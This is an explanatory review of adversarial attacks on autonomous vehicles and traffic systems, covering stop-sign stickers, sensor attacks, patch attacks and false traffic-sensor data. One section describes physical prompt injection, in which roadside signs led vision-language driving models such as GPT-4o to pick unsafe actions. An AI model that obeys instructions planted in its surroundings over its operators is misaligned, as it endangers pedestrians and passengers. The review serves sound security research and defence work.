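If the detector can first recognise the object at 45 metres, an attacker facing the two-second tracker can't erase it in time and can only stop the tracker from accepting it at all. To do that, the attack has to prevent any run of six consecutive detections as the car closes from 45 metres to 23, which takes 1.3 seconds or about 40 frames.

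A long memory also preserves false objects, much as spatial memorisation does for signs.

### What happened when the car could react

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested the chain from detection to the car's response in a closed loop, where the car's reaction determines what its sensors record next. They printed full-size stop signs with RP2, SIB and FTE attack patterns and filmed them at the roadside from 45 metres down to 4. They used the videos to calculate how often four detectors missed each sign at each distance. A simulated car then drove towards a stop sign at 25 to 35 mph, and the simulator discarded the car's detections at those rates.

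The car never ran an altered stop sign in cases where it stopped correctly for an unaltered one. Yet the attacks hid the signs from the detectors about 45% of the time on average, and the RP2 attack hid them 71% of the time.

That 71% is mostly an effect of distance. YOLO v2 didn't detect even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres, and five of the nine distance ranges in the average lie beyond that. A stop sign with no stickers would have counted as a successful attack about 66% of the time under the same scoring. At closer range, the tracker picked up the sign before the car reached its braking point. At 30 mph, for example, the car needed about 15 metres to brake, and YOLO v3 still detected the SIB sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

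The team then redesigned the attacks to take the car into account and called the new design SysAdv. The first change was to how the attacks handle the sign's size in the image. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears $s = Lf_c/D$ pixels wide, where $f_c$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. For a car at constant speed, the number of frames at each size is proportional to $1/s^2$, so the car records about four times as many frames with a sign near 50 pixels wide as near 100. Earlier attacks had treated all sizes as equally common.

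The second change was to optimise the pattern only for distances between the car's braking distance and the detector's maximum range. At shorter distances, the car can't stop in time even if it detects the sign, and at longer ones the detector can't detect the sign even without SysAdv's pattern.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Runs with a violation, original | Runs with a violation, SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
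| RP2, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% (after a further adjustment) |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The average rise is about 70 percentage points. Neither change achieved this alone: the size correction added 20 points and the narrower range 28.

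These results support Lu's position on the stop-sign attacks of the time, for roughly the reason Lu gave. They also show that the protection disappeared once someone optimised an attack for the right stretch of road. Even the original result depended on the car's settings. In a further test at 35 mph with gentler braking, the unmodified FTE pattern caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with Autoware's. It caused none with hard braking.

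Attacks were more effective against pedestrian detection than against stop-sign detection. An older attack that prints a pattern on a T-shirt led to a collision in 47% of simulated runs, and the redesigned version raised this to 82%. So the finding that earlier attacks had no effect on the car should not be generalized beyond stop signs.

Each combination had only ten runs, and zero violations in ten runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. The simulator also discarded detections at random, frame by frame. On a road, misses probably occur in consecutive frames, which makes a tracker lose an object. The simulation may therefore have underestimated the attacks. It may also have overestimated them, because the attacker knew the detector and the car had only a camera to find the sign.

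More recent work shows the same gap between an attack's success rate and its effect on driving. *Off the Rails* (2026) tests printed patches against planners that turn sensor data directly into a path. On one recorded drive, an optimised patch doubled two planners' collision rates from 16.7% to 33.3%, while a patch with a random texture scored a 100% success rate against another planner without changing its collision rate. The collision rates for that drive are all multiples of one in twelve, so the doubling may come from two additional scenes. The results across all the drives are better evidence, with the share of dangerously short times to collision rising from 4.9% to 22.8% for one planner.

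In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), the attacker falsifies data that vehicles share with each other. In closed-loop simulation, the attack made a stopped vehicle appear to be outside the victim's lane, and the victim's car braked late in four of ten cases. The time to collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5, and in the worst case to 0.1 seconds at 22 km/h. Closed loops can also hide errors. *ReasonBreak* (2026), a study of driving models that reason in words, reports that pushing an already unstable car off its path can mask one failure while causing another.

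### Which errors end in a collision and which in a stop

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 121 papers and drew a graph for each attack, from the first false reading to the physical result. Each link in the graph has a condition that must hold for the error to travel further. The main chains for cars are these:

| Error | Usual result | What has to be true |
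|---|---|---|
| A real obstacle goes undetected | Collision | The misses continue through nearly every frame, the obstacle is close, and no other sensor corrects them |
| A false obstacle appears | Hard braking or a standstill | It appears close to the car, lasts for several frames, and no other sensor overrules it |
| A tracked object drifts the wrong way | Either | The attacker controls the false positions precisely over several frames |
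| The car misjudges its own position | Leaving the lane or road | The error persists and the attacked sensor dominates the position estimate |
| The car misreads a sign | A traffic violation | No map contradicts the camera, and the sign matters at that moment |

The tracker's memory helps a false obstacle persist and makes a real one harder to hide, so it is easier to cause a needless stop than to make the car hit someone. A needless stop is usually less serious, although a car behind may not stop in time.

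Distance limits both attacks. Zhang and colleagues consider it difficult to create a false LiDAR object within 5 metres of a car with modern sensors. However, a moving false object farther away may be enough if the car's software predicts that it is about to cross the car's path.

The planner can also filter out an error. For example, Apollo doesn't predict a path for an object that is moving too slowly. Zhang and colleagues argue that this rule would stop a published attack that makes a parked car appear to start moving. In a simplified research pipeline without the rule, the attack would appear to succeed.

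Some errors can cause harm even when the detector still detects the object. In a test on recorded data, Zhang's team made a detector label a nearby vehicle alternately as a car and a motorcycle. The tracker treated these as two objects. After half a second it discarded the original track, and the new one was too recent for the software to predict the vehicle's path. In another test, LiDAR data that arrived one second late made a fusion detector miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead.

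The graphs are based on expert judgement, not measurements. Two specialists built each one by hand, and 15 other researchers checked graphs of papers they had written or knew well. Most found the graphs accurate, but only 53% were satisfied with how the graphs handled uncertainty. The conditions in the table are also mostly untested. Of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, researchers had evaluated only four against sensor fusion.

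Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026) set stricter criteria for a second review, *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, and kept 21 of 9,748 papers. To qualify, a study had to attack a neural network and report what the vehicle then did. Eighteen of the 21 concern cars and three concern drones.

Wrong steering outputs typically took the vehicle out of its lane, sometimes into a wall. Missed or false objects led to crashes or sudden changes of speed. SlowTrack, an attack that only slows perception down by flooding it with false boxes, caused crashes in 95% of attempts. This fits the calculation above, in which a correct detection that arrives half a second late can still end in a 36 km/h impact.

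Thirteen of the studies test attacks on perception, and seven test attacks on networks that steer directly from sensor data. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues take the large number of attacks on object detection as a sign that it is the most vulnerable part of the car. Researchers may equally have chosen it because image networks are the best-studied target and ready-made attacks were available. Most of the tests took place in simulators, only four of the 21 attacks worked without inside knowledge of the network, and only one study reported a crash with a pedestrian.

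### Attacks on cars outside the laboratory

A few demonstrations did change how a production car drove. In *Too Good to Be Safe* (2021), Jing and colleagues placed three white marks on the road. A Tesla's lane-keeping software detected them as a lane line and steered towards the opposite lane. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi and colleagues projected images of people and road signs onto roads and other flat surfaces, and driver-assistance systems responded as if the people and signs were real. Neither team needed to know how the car's neural network worked.

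This is stronger evidence than a false symbol on a dashboard. But both tests used driver-assistance systems, where a person is supposed to watch the road, and the software is now several years old. In Sato's test, a development vehicle hit a mock car at 5 km/h. None of these tests shows what a current robotaxi would do.

Neither review describes a malicious attack of this kind on a car in traffic. Zhang and colleagues searched Google Scholar and DBLP, an index of computer science papers, for work published from 2015 to 2025. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues searched three academic databases up to January 2024. The 2026 studies of sign, sensor and fusion attacks also describe only researchers' own tests. Searches like these find experiments but would miss an attack recorded only in a police file, an insurance claim or a robotaxi company's incident log.

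One likely reason for the absence is that cruder methods work, such as taking down the stop sign, as Frosst objected. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) adds that knocking a sign over works in any light and from any angle, and that cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because some blow over in the wind. In July 2023, activists from the group Safe Street Rebel immobilised driverless taxis in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars stood still until someone removed the cones.

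Few methods stop a car more effectively than a cone or a covered sensor, but these are less suited to causing a crash. A car can often detect that a camera has gone dark and stop, but it has no reason to stop when a pedestrian is missing from an otherwise normal list of objects. An adversarial pattern that people overlook can also stay in place for weeks. That advantage matters mainly to a patient attacker who wants to remain unnoticed, and there may be few such people.

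The absence of known cases is some evidence that these attacks are not both easy and attractive. Like a low crash rate, it doesn't prove that the cars would withstand one. Even if Waymo's 271 million driverless miles had included no attacks, the 95% upper limit on the past attack rate would still be about one per 90 million miles.

Some attacks may also have gone unrecognised. If a car runs a stop sign because of a sticker, its log shows a missed detection, much like one caused by glare or a dirty lens. The sticker may be gone by the time anyone investigates, and a laser pulse leaves no trace at the roadside. Investigators could replay the recorded sensor data, but a failure on the replay wouldn't prove an attack, because networks also fail without one. Until there is a way to tell a deliberate attack from an ordinary perception error after a crash, investigators can't use crash statistics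 to measure how often such attacks happen.

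## What changes when a driving model can read and reason in words?

A detector chooses from a fixed list of classes, so it can't interpret a handwritten board that reads "Bridge closed, turn left". A vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together, can read the board and work out what to do. Such a model can replace much of the chain from detection to planning. It also gives attackers a new way to target the car, by writing it an instruction.

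### One model instead of a chain

*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) describes a small research model of this kind. The model takes a camera image, the car's current state written as text, and a navigation instruction. The software converts all three into one sequence of tokens, which are lists of numbers that each represent a piece of text or a patch of the image. From this sequence, the network produces a throttle value between 0 and 1, a steering value between −1 and 1, and a written explanation.

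Researchers call a model that outputs actions a vision-language-action (VLA) model. Some designs output a path or a decision such as "brake" instead of direct controls. *Vega* (2026) trains a model to follow driving instructions in ordinary language, so that the path it plans through a scene depends on the instructions.

The model's written explanation is not a reliable guide to what the car will do. In *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models*, Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen (2026) shifted the attention of the driving model Alpamayo-R1 towards particular road users in 50 lane-change scenarios. The planned path moved by about 17 cm on average, and by up to about 140 cm sideways, but the written reasoning never changed, so someone who checked only the text would have missed the change of path. They trace this to how their method injects the shift, so the text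 may be more sensitive to other disturbances.

At least one carmaker, XPENG of China, already sells such a system, for driver assistance rather than robotaxis. The full rollout was on 22 September, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026). Sia (2026) reports in *XPENG Introduces TuringPAI, Bringing Second-Generation VLA Models to Orin-X Chips* that the company is extending the model to cars with another type of chip. 凤凰网's *小鹏披露第二代VLA进展* (2026) reports that XPENG has tested it in Germany, the Netherlands and France since July and plans the first global deliveries for the first half of 2027.

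None of the attacks below targeted XPENG's system. Their targets were general-purpose models and three research models for driving: Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD.

### When a sign becomes an instruction

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write a vision-language model as

$$y = f_l\big(f_v(I),\, f_t(p)\big).$$

The vision encoder $f_v$ turns the image $I$ into vectors in the same space that $f_t$ uses for the written prompt $p$, and the language model $f_l$ combines the two into the answer $y$. Nothing in the formula gives the car developer's words more authority than words on a piece of cardboard in the image. Both reach the same language model, which may act on either.

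Security researchers call this prompt injection. Unlike in a sticker attack, the model reads the sign correctly and does what it says.

CHAI's attacker doesn't know the model's parameters but can query the model in advance and knows the developer's prompt. A language model proposes short phrases, and a search program then looks for a combination of wording and colours that works across many views of a scene. The team tested the resulting signs on four tasks:

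- A drone has to choose the safer of two rooftops for an emergency landing.
- A car at a crossing has to choose its next action, using the questions of DriveLM, a research driving system, and six camera images.
- A police drone running CloudTrack, a tracking system, has to find a particular patrol car.
- A small robotic car has to stop because another one blocks its way.

The table shows how often two models, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, gave the attacker's chosen answer. The team had not used any of these images to design the signs.

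| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Driving (DriveLM) | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Tracking (CloudTrack) | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Robotic car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robotic car, sign beside the route | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

The evidence that the attack works against GPT-4o is strong. The driving result for InternVL2.5 is much weaker, because the model already gave the attacker's answer a third of the time without a sign. Adding the sign raised that rate by 18 percentage points, but the rates with and without the sign each have a margin of error of about 15 points.

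An older method, SceneTAP, designs its text for one image at a time. On the images used to design the signs, SceneTAP changed GPT-4o's landing decision 6% of the time, compared with 73% for CHAI. The gap was smaller in the tracking task, with 77% for SceneTAP and 92% for CHAI.

The robotic car's results count the commands that the models gave for photographs from its camera, so they measure the models' output rather than the car's driving. Only a simulated drone landing tested the whole loop from image to action. The drone chose the clear roof every time when there was no sign, but it chose the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs when there was a sign.

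The driving test also used the two models without any extra training for driving. Both date from 2024, and a specialised or newer model might respond differently.

### Would a knowledgeable model notice that a sign is absurd?

It is reasonable to expect these models to be harder to fool than a detector. They have learned from enormous amounts of text and images, and Burbano and colleagues describe common-sense reasoning as the main reason to use them in robots. A model that has learned what road signs are for might ignore a sheet of paper with an instruction to drive into a crowd.

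A driving model that can read a sign sometimes refuses to follow it. In one of the CHAI team's early attempts, someone held up a sign saying "Proceed" while pedestrians were crossing, and GPT-4o correctly decided to stop. But when the team changed the sign's colours and kept the word, the model decided to go. A person would give both signs the same authority, so the first refusal can't have rested on a firm judgement about who may direct traffic.

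Recognising the danger did not prevent the mistake either. In the robotic car test, GPT-4o noted that the car could hit something if it moved forward, but then took the sign as suggesting that this was safe. In another example, a CHAI sign made the model turn left at a real stop sign.

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a small test in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*. They gave four chatbots a name, asked them to count the traffic lights in a picture, and placed a contrary instruction in the scene. All four followed the instruction when it was addressed to their own name and ignored it when it was addressed to a different name. Two of the four also ignored a general instruction. The models' responses depended on whom the text addressed, not on whether a street sign was a legitimate source of instructions.

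In larger tests with ten models, the attack usually worked more than 70% of the time in simulation, and between 80% and 98% of the time with a real ground vehicle. The main exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku, at 16% to 35%. Ling and colleagues suggest that it was worse at reading text in images. Burbano and colleagues similarly attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability on unfamiliar images to better reading. If they are right, a model can become easier to attack as it gets better at reading text in images, unless its judgement also improves.

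The ground vehicle results also depended on distance. Attacks succeeded 81% to 99% of the time at one metre but 5% to 36% at five metres, as the text became too small to read. A car needs to see a sign from much farther away, so an attack on the road would need far larger lettering, which more people would notice.

Models can also ignore text they should obey. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a driving test in which an unprotected model mistook an advertisement for an instruction to turn right. The same model, told to drive forward, drove past a "Road Closed" sign. Making the model more sceptical of text would help with the first mistake but could make the second more common.

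### Patterns that nobody can read

Vision-language models also remain vulnerable to attacks with meaningless patterns. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026), Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues placed such patterns on advertising panels in the CARLA driving simulator. In one scenario, the car drove at 30 km/h towards a pedestrian on a crosswalk, and the pattern was meant to make the model recommend accelerating. In the other, the car drove at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier, and the pattern was meant to make the model recommend turning towards it.

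| Model | Accelerate at the crosswalk | Pedestrian mentioned: without / with pattern | Turn towards the barrier | Barrier mentioned: without / with pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 73% | 92% / 21% | 79% | 89% / 48% |
| OmniDrive | 72% | 90% / 35% | 76% | 91% / 58% |
| LeapVAD | 68% | 95% / 48% | 82% | 87% / 52% |

The models recommended an unsafe action in 4% to 6% of frames without the pattern. When the pattern was present, the errors lasted six to eight sampled frames in a row, about three seconds, so requiring the same recommendation across a few frames would not have removed them.

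The pattern didn't work only by hiding things. If a model mentions the danger in a share $D$ of frames and recommends the unsafe action in a share $A$, it must do both in at least

$$D + A - 1$$

of them. For LeapVAD on the highway, this is 0.52 + 0.82 − 1, or about a third of frames. (The study looked for words such as "barrier" in the model's description, so this is a rough measure.) As with CHAI's signs, the model could describe the hazard and still recommend driving into it.

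The crosswalk pattern had a surprisingly large effect for its size. At the critical distance of 10 metres, it covered only 5% to 7% of the image's width. Dolphins works with images 336 pixels wide, so if the software shrinks the whole frame, the pattern is only about 17 to 24 pixels across. Burbano and colleagues also tried a conventional pattern on the rooftop task with another model. It worked 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the image's area, and 40% of the time when it covered 64%. They suspect that step-by-step reasoning helped the model resist a pattern designed to force one final answer. The driving patterns targeted a whole sentence, including a false reason for the action, which may partly explain the difference.

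An attacker may not know which model a car uses. In Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, the same group applied the patterns made for each of the three models to the other two. If $S_{ij}$ is the success rate on model $j$ of a pattern made for model $i$, the transfer rate is

$$T_{ij} = \frac{S_{ij}}{S_{ii}}.$$

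The study reports transfer rates of 73% to 92%, with 58% to 74% success on the unfamiliar models. Two of the transfer rates, one for the crosswalk and one for the highway, don't follow from the formula. At the crosswalk, LeapVAD's pattern succeeded 71.7% of the time on LeapVAD and 72.1% on OmniDrive. That is a transfer rate of 101%, but the study reports 85%.

The correction makes the threat look slightly worse and weakens the explanation for why the attack transfers between models. Fernandez and colleagues attribute the transfer mainly to similar vision encoders, and think that OmniDrive's different encoder partly protects it. But LeapVAD's pattern worked better on OmniDrive than on Dolphins, whose encoder is supposed to be more similar to LeapVAD's. Combining the models' predictions helped only modestly, and the attack still succeeded 58% to 64% of the time.

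Neither study gives a collision rate, and the transfer study used only five runs for each combination. Their estimates of how vulnerable the models are also differ. OmniDrive's crosswalk figure is 72% in one and 84% in the other, although the town, scenario and type of attack are the same. It is therefore too early to rank the three designs. The patterns have not been tested on a production car, and most sign attacks transferred to production cars failed.

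*Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Kong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pattern that covers an entire simulated car. The researchers optimised it to disturb a driving model's internal representation of the image instead of a particular answer, so that it would work whatever the user asked. In tests on the Dolphins model in the CARLA simulator, the pattern corrupted 78% of planning answers, 56% of predictions and 28% of scene descriptions, while a random pattern had no effect.

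Planning success fell from 78% at 5 metres to 56% at 10, and the attack worked mainly when the attacker knew the model's parameters. The camera also looked down at 22.5, 45 or 67.5 degrees, which are unusual angles for a car. At 45 degrees and 5 metres away, a camera is about 3.5 metres above its target. The attack was weakest at 22.5 degrees, the angle closest to that of another driver's camera.

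Some evidence suggests that training a model for driving helps it resist attacks. In *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026) used a surrogate model to alter recorded driving videos. On one dataset, the attack succeeded in 96.5% of cases against the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL but in only 47.1% against Dolphins, a driving model. However, the study measured success by how many words a model's descriptions had in common before and after the attack. By this measure, a model that always writes in the same style would look robust, and a harmless change of wording could count as a successful attack. The changes were also made digitally, so the study did not test whether they would still work when captured by a camera.

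### What a defence recovers

In *NutVLM*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a defence that first sorts images into clean ones, ones with a local patch and ones with noise across the whole picture. It covers a suspected patch in grey. For noise, it adds words to the prompt that are meant to direct the model's attention back to the scene. The scores below, out of 100, are for Dolphins' answers to questions about driving scenes and traffic signs.

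| Attack | No defence: clean | No defence: strongest attack | NutVLM: clean | NutVLM: strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise across the image | 45.0 | 40.9 | 46.8 | 41.7 |
| Local patch | 55.6 | 50.9 | 56.1 | 53.6 |

NutVLM recovers more than half of the points lost to patches. Against noise, its advantage is smaller under attack (0.9 points) than on clean images (1.8 points), so it seems to improve answers slightly in general without making the model more resistant to noise. The whole system processes only 0.44 images per second, and a car at 60 km/h travels 38 metres in the time it takes to process one. Without the prompt correction, the speed rises only to 0.46 images per second, so most of the delay comes from the rest of the system.

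Peng and colleagues describe their main test attack, CADA, as adaptive, but its designers built it against driving models, not NutVLM. In the usual sense, an adaptive attacker knows how the detector separates clean images from altered ones and tries to make altered images pass as clean. NutVLM has not been tested against such an attack. The tests also did not include written instructions. A detector of strange patterns may miss a neatly printed fake sign, and if the defence did cover the fake in grey, it might also cover real signs.

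Ling and colleagues tested defences against hostile text in the image. Masking all text worked best, but it also removed the signs that the vehicle needed. Masking only suspicious keywords kept those signs but let many attacks through, because a hostile instruction can consist of ordinary words. Telling the model to ignore text in its surroundings involved the same trade-off between stopping attacks and keeping useful signs.

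### Who may tell a car what to do?

A smart speaker can restrict commands to household members. Burbano and colleagues point out that this kind of authentication does not work on a public street, where a car may have to obey a road worker it has never encountered. They argue that the car should instead assess whether an instruction is appropriate to its surroundings and task.

The framework in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* tries to judge whether to trust a sign by comparing its text with the rest of the scene. When a sign reading "Safe to land" lay on a roof full of people, the framework rejected the sign and chose the other roof. It also stopped for a "Road Closed" sign that the unprotected model had ignored.

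Such a check works when the picture contradicts the text, but nothing in a picture of an empty road contradicts a false detour sign. If the sign looks exactly like a genuine one, no network can tell them apart from the image alone, and human drivers would follow it too.

False alarms also matter, because genuine signs are far more common than hostile ones. Suppose a car reads 10,000 genuine signs for every hostile one, and its check wrongly rejects one genuine sign in a thousand. It will then ignore ten genuine signs for each hostile one it meets, and any of the ten could mark a road closure.

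A car could instead follow a simple rule that text may make it more cautious but never less. A sign could then stop the car but not send it towards a pedestrian. However, anyone could still stop traffic with a handwritten sign, and the rule would fail at roadworks where a worker's sign directs cars past a red light or into the oncoming lane. Telling a legitimate sign from a hostile instruction remains an open problem, because both are just text beside the road.

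## What can false sensor readings do to a city's traffic management?

Traffic management software uses data from road sensors, phones and vehicles. An attacker who can change this data does not need physical tools such as stickers or lasers. The damage depends on whether the data feeds a forecast, a traffic light or a navigation app.

### How a forecast uses neighbouring sensors

For a forecaster that treats road sensors as the nodes of a graph, Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, gives the formula

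$$\hat{Y} = f_\theta(X; A).$$

$X$ contains the last twelve readings from every sensor, together with the time of day, and $A$ records which sensors are linked by road. The output $\hat{Y}$ contains the next twelve readings.

Each layer of the network mixes a sensor's values with those of its neighbours. Suppose one sensor reads 65 mph and the next one down the road reads 25. A layer that weights the two equally produces 45, a reasonable first guess if the queue ahead is growing towards the first sensor. Training sets the actual weights. This mixing can also carry a false reading into the forecasts for sensors that the attacker never touched.

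Large navigation services already use such networks to estimate arrival times. *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Google Maps network cut the number of bad estimates by more than 40% in cities like Sydney. Baidu Maps uses a graph model of how congestion spreads, and the model serves billions of requests a day, according to *DuETA* (2022). The attacks below targeted research forecasters, not these services.

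Early attacks on traffic forecasting models suggested that graph networks were more fragile than traditional models. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Network-wide Multi-step Traffic State Prediction Models* (2021) described attacks that degraded two graph networks without knowledge of their design, while traditional models lost less than 3% of their performance. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models* (2022) proved that robustness depends on the number of attacked sensors, the size of the permitted change to their readings and the largest number of links at any node. It also found that adversarial training improved robustness considerably.

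### Why a city-wide average hides an attack on one route

Zhang argues that this last result was too reassuring, because earlier studies measured the average error across a whole city. Someone who wants to divert traffic from one road doesn't need to change that average much.

One of Zhang's datasets, PEMS-BAY, covers 325 sensors. In one test, an attack on five connected sensors raised a forecaster's error there from 2 mph to 29. If the error at the other 320 sensors stays at 2 mph, the average becomes

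$$\frac{320 \times 2 + 5 \times 29}{325} \approx 2.4 \text{ mph}.$$

The attack makes the forecast for the targeted route useless but raises the city-wide error by only 0.4 mph. An operator might not notice even that increase, because operators usually check forecasts against later readings from the same sensors, which the attacker may also be falsifying.

Zhang tested five traffic forecasting models on three datasets. METR-LA (207 sensors) and PEMS-BAY contain speeds, and PeMS-D4 (307 sensors) contains vehicle counts per five minutes. Every attack targeted a corridor of five connected sensors. A conventional attack, which can change each reading only within a fixed limit, raised the error in speed forecasts for the corridor from 1.9–6.5 mph to 5.5–29 mph.

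Attacking the sensors with the most links worked best in three of four comparisons, and an attacker needs only a road map to identify them. Gaining control of the sensors is probably harder. Zhang cites research suggesting that electromagnetic interference can make a loop detector register a nonexistent vehicle or miss a real one.

### False readings shaped like a traffic jam

A fixed budget makes sense for images, where the attacker wants people to overlook the change. A hacked road sensor can report any plausible speed. Zhang therefore replaced the budget with a requirement that the false readings resemble real congestion:

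$$\min_{\delta}\; \sum_{i \in S_t} \ell\big(f_\theta(X+\delta)_i,\, y^{\text{jam}}\big) + \lambda_1\|\delta\|_1 + \lambda_2 R_{\text{sp}} + \lambda_3 R_{\text{tm}}$$

The first term pushes the forecasts for the target sensors $S_t$ towards a jam, and the second keeps the changes few and small. $R_{\text{sp}}$ penalises each sensor for differing from the average of its neighbours. A sensor that drops to 58 mph while its neighbours stay at 68 adds 10 to the penalty, but only 1 if they drop to 59 as well. The attack therefore also changes the sensors next to the corridor.

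$R_{\text{tm}}$ penalises jerky changes over time. For three successive readings, it computes the third minus twice the second plus the first. Readings of 68, 66 and 64 give 0, while 68, 58 and 68 give 20.

Adversarial training on small, irregular changes trains a forecaster to ignore readings that fluctuate in ways real traffic doesn't. It can't do the same for a smooth slowdown across several neighbouring sensors, because real jams start that way. If a real jam and an attack produce identical readings, the forecaster makes the same prediction for both, much as a car's network gives the same output when a hidden pedestrian and an empty road produce the same sensor data.

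The table gives the corridor error under this attack, in mph for the first two datasets and in vehicles per five minutes for PeMS-D4. "Small changes" and "false jams" are the kinds of attack used in adversarial training. VetTraffic is Zhang's own defence.

| Forecaster and dataset | No defence | Trained on small changes | Trained on false jams | VetTraffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet, PEMS-BAY | 41.1 | 39.7 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
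| Graph WaveNet, METR-LA | 30.5 | 28.5 | 29.3 | 26.6 |
| Graph WaveNet, PeMS-D4 | 61.5 | 77.2 | 36.5 | 32.2 |
| STGCN, PEMS-BAY | 47.3 | 45.5 | 13.7 | 12.6 |
| STGCN, METR-LA | 29.7 | 33.0 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| STGCN, PeMS-D4 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 26.6 | 19.9 |
| DCRNN, PEMS-BAY | 56.5 | 48.7 | 17.2 | 15.0 |
| DCRNN, METR-LA | 41.2 | 32.9 | 25.9 | 20.0 |
| DCRNN, PeMS-D4 | 102.5 | 74.7 | 26.2 | 24.2 |
| STTN, PEMS-BAY | 40.2 | 20.4 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
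| STTN, METR-LA | 29.3 | 30.7 | 20.9 | 21.8 |
| STTN, PeMS-D4 | 36.9 | 13.6 | 17.5 | 17.2 |
| STAGGCN, PEMS-BAY | 76.4 | 72.0 | 34.2 | 27.1 |
| STAGGCN, METR-LA | 105.0 | 97.2 | 59.3 | 50.0 |
| STAGGCN, PeMS-D4 | 137.2 | 145.0 | 32.8 | 32.4 |

Training on small changes reduced the error by only 6% in the median setting and increased it in five of the fifteen settings. The shape of the false readings may be only part of the reason, because this attack was also stronger in other ways. It had no fixed limit on the size of each change, and it controlled the corridor's five sensors and its neighbours.

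Some of the errors are too large to be dangerous, because software that rejects impossible speeds would catch them without any machine learning. Freeway traffic rarely goes much faster than 75 mph, so an average error of 105 mph means that the network was forecasting negative speeds or speeds well above 100 mph.

### Checking a sensor against its neighbours

VetTraffic adds a detector in front of the forecaster. For each sensor, the detector calculates how much the reading differs from what the sensors upstream and downstream imply, and checks whether the reading changes over time as traffic normally does. It uses both results to produce a suspicion score between 0 and 1.

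A small additional network uses the detector's score, the neighbours' average and the differences to adjust the forecaster's input. The detector doesn't delete a suspicious reading or replace it with the neighbours' average, which would fail if the neighbours' readings were false too. The forecaster is the version trained on false jams, and its parameters stay fixed.

VetTraffic, which combines training on false jams with a detector, had a lower error than the training alone in 13 of the 15 settings. It tied in one and did slightly worse in another, both on METR-LA. Accuracy without an attack hardly changed. Most of the protection came from the training, which cut the undefended error by 55% in the median setting. The detector then removed 12% of the remaining error. In one of the 13 settings where VetTraffic beat the training alone (STTN on PeMS-D4), the older training on small changes did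 better than both.

The detector also distinguished attacks from ordinary slow traffic. It flagged none of the slowest quarter of normal inputs, compared with 62% to 100% of the attacked inputs. A sudden road closure or crash might be harder to recognise, and Zhang acknowledges that a real event resembling an attack could trigger a false alarm.

Comparing a sensor with its neighbours works less well when the attacker controls more of them. On PEMS-BAY, VetTraffic's error with the STGCN forecaster rose from 12.6 mph to 32.8 mph when the attack extended from the corridor's immediate neighbours to sensors three links away. Training on false jams alone gave an error of 34.8 mph under the wider attack, so the detector added little.

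These tests assumed an attacker who knew the forecaster and the detector completely. When the attacker also tried to keep the suspicion score low, the error with Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY rose from 11.9 to 13.6 mph. The error without the detector was 14.2 mph, so this removed about three quarters of the detector's advantage. The main results came from attacks with 40 optimisation steps. In a separate check, the error kept rising with more steps, from 5.1 after 10 to 23.8 after 80, so an attacker who ran more than 40 could probably do more damage than the table shows.

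A real attacker would not have full knowledge of the forecasting model. Attacks computed on a surrogate model of a different design still increased the error for every pair of forecasters, but by less than attacks computed with full knowledge.

### Five miles of freeway

In one of Zhang's examples, traffic on a PEMS-BAY corridor is moving at 68.1 mph, and the attacker makes the sensors report a mild slowdown to 58.6 mph. A driver would need about 4.4 minutes to travel five miles at the true speed, but about 5.1 minutes at the reported speed.

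| | Speed | Time for five miles | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| True traffic | 68.1 mph | 4.4 minutes | – |
| Forecast without a defence | 31 mph | 9.7 minutes | 120% |
| Forecast after training on false jams | 53.9 mph | 5.6 minutes | 26% |
| Forecast with VetTraffic | 60.3 mph | 5.0 minutes | 13% |

Zhang reports that false sensor readings raise travel time by 26% when the forecaster has been adversarially trained. Without a defence, the forecast travel time more than doubles.

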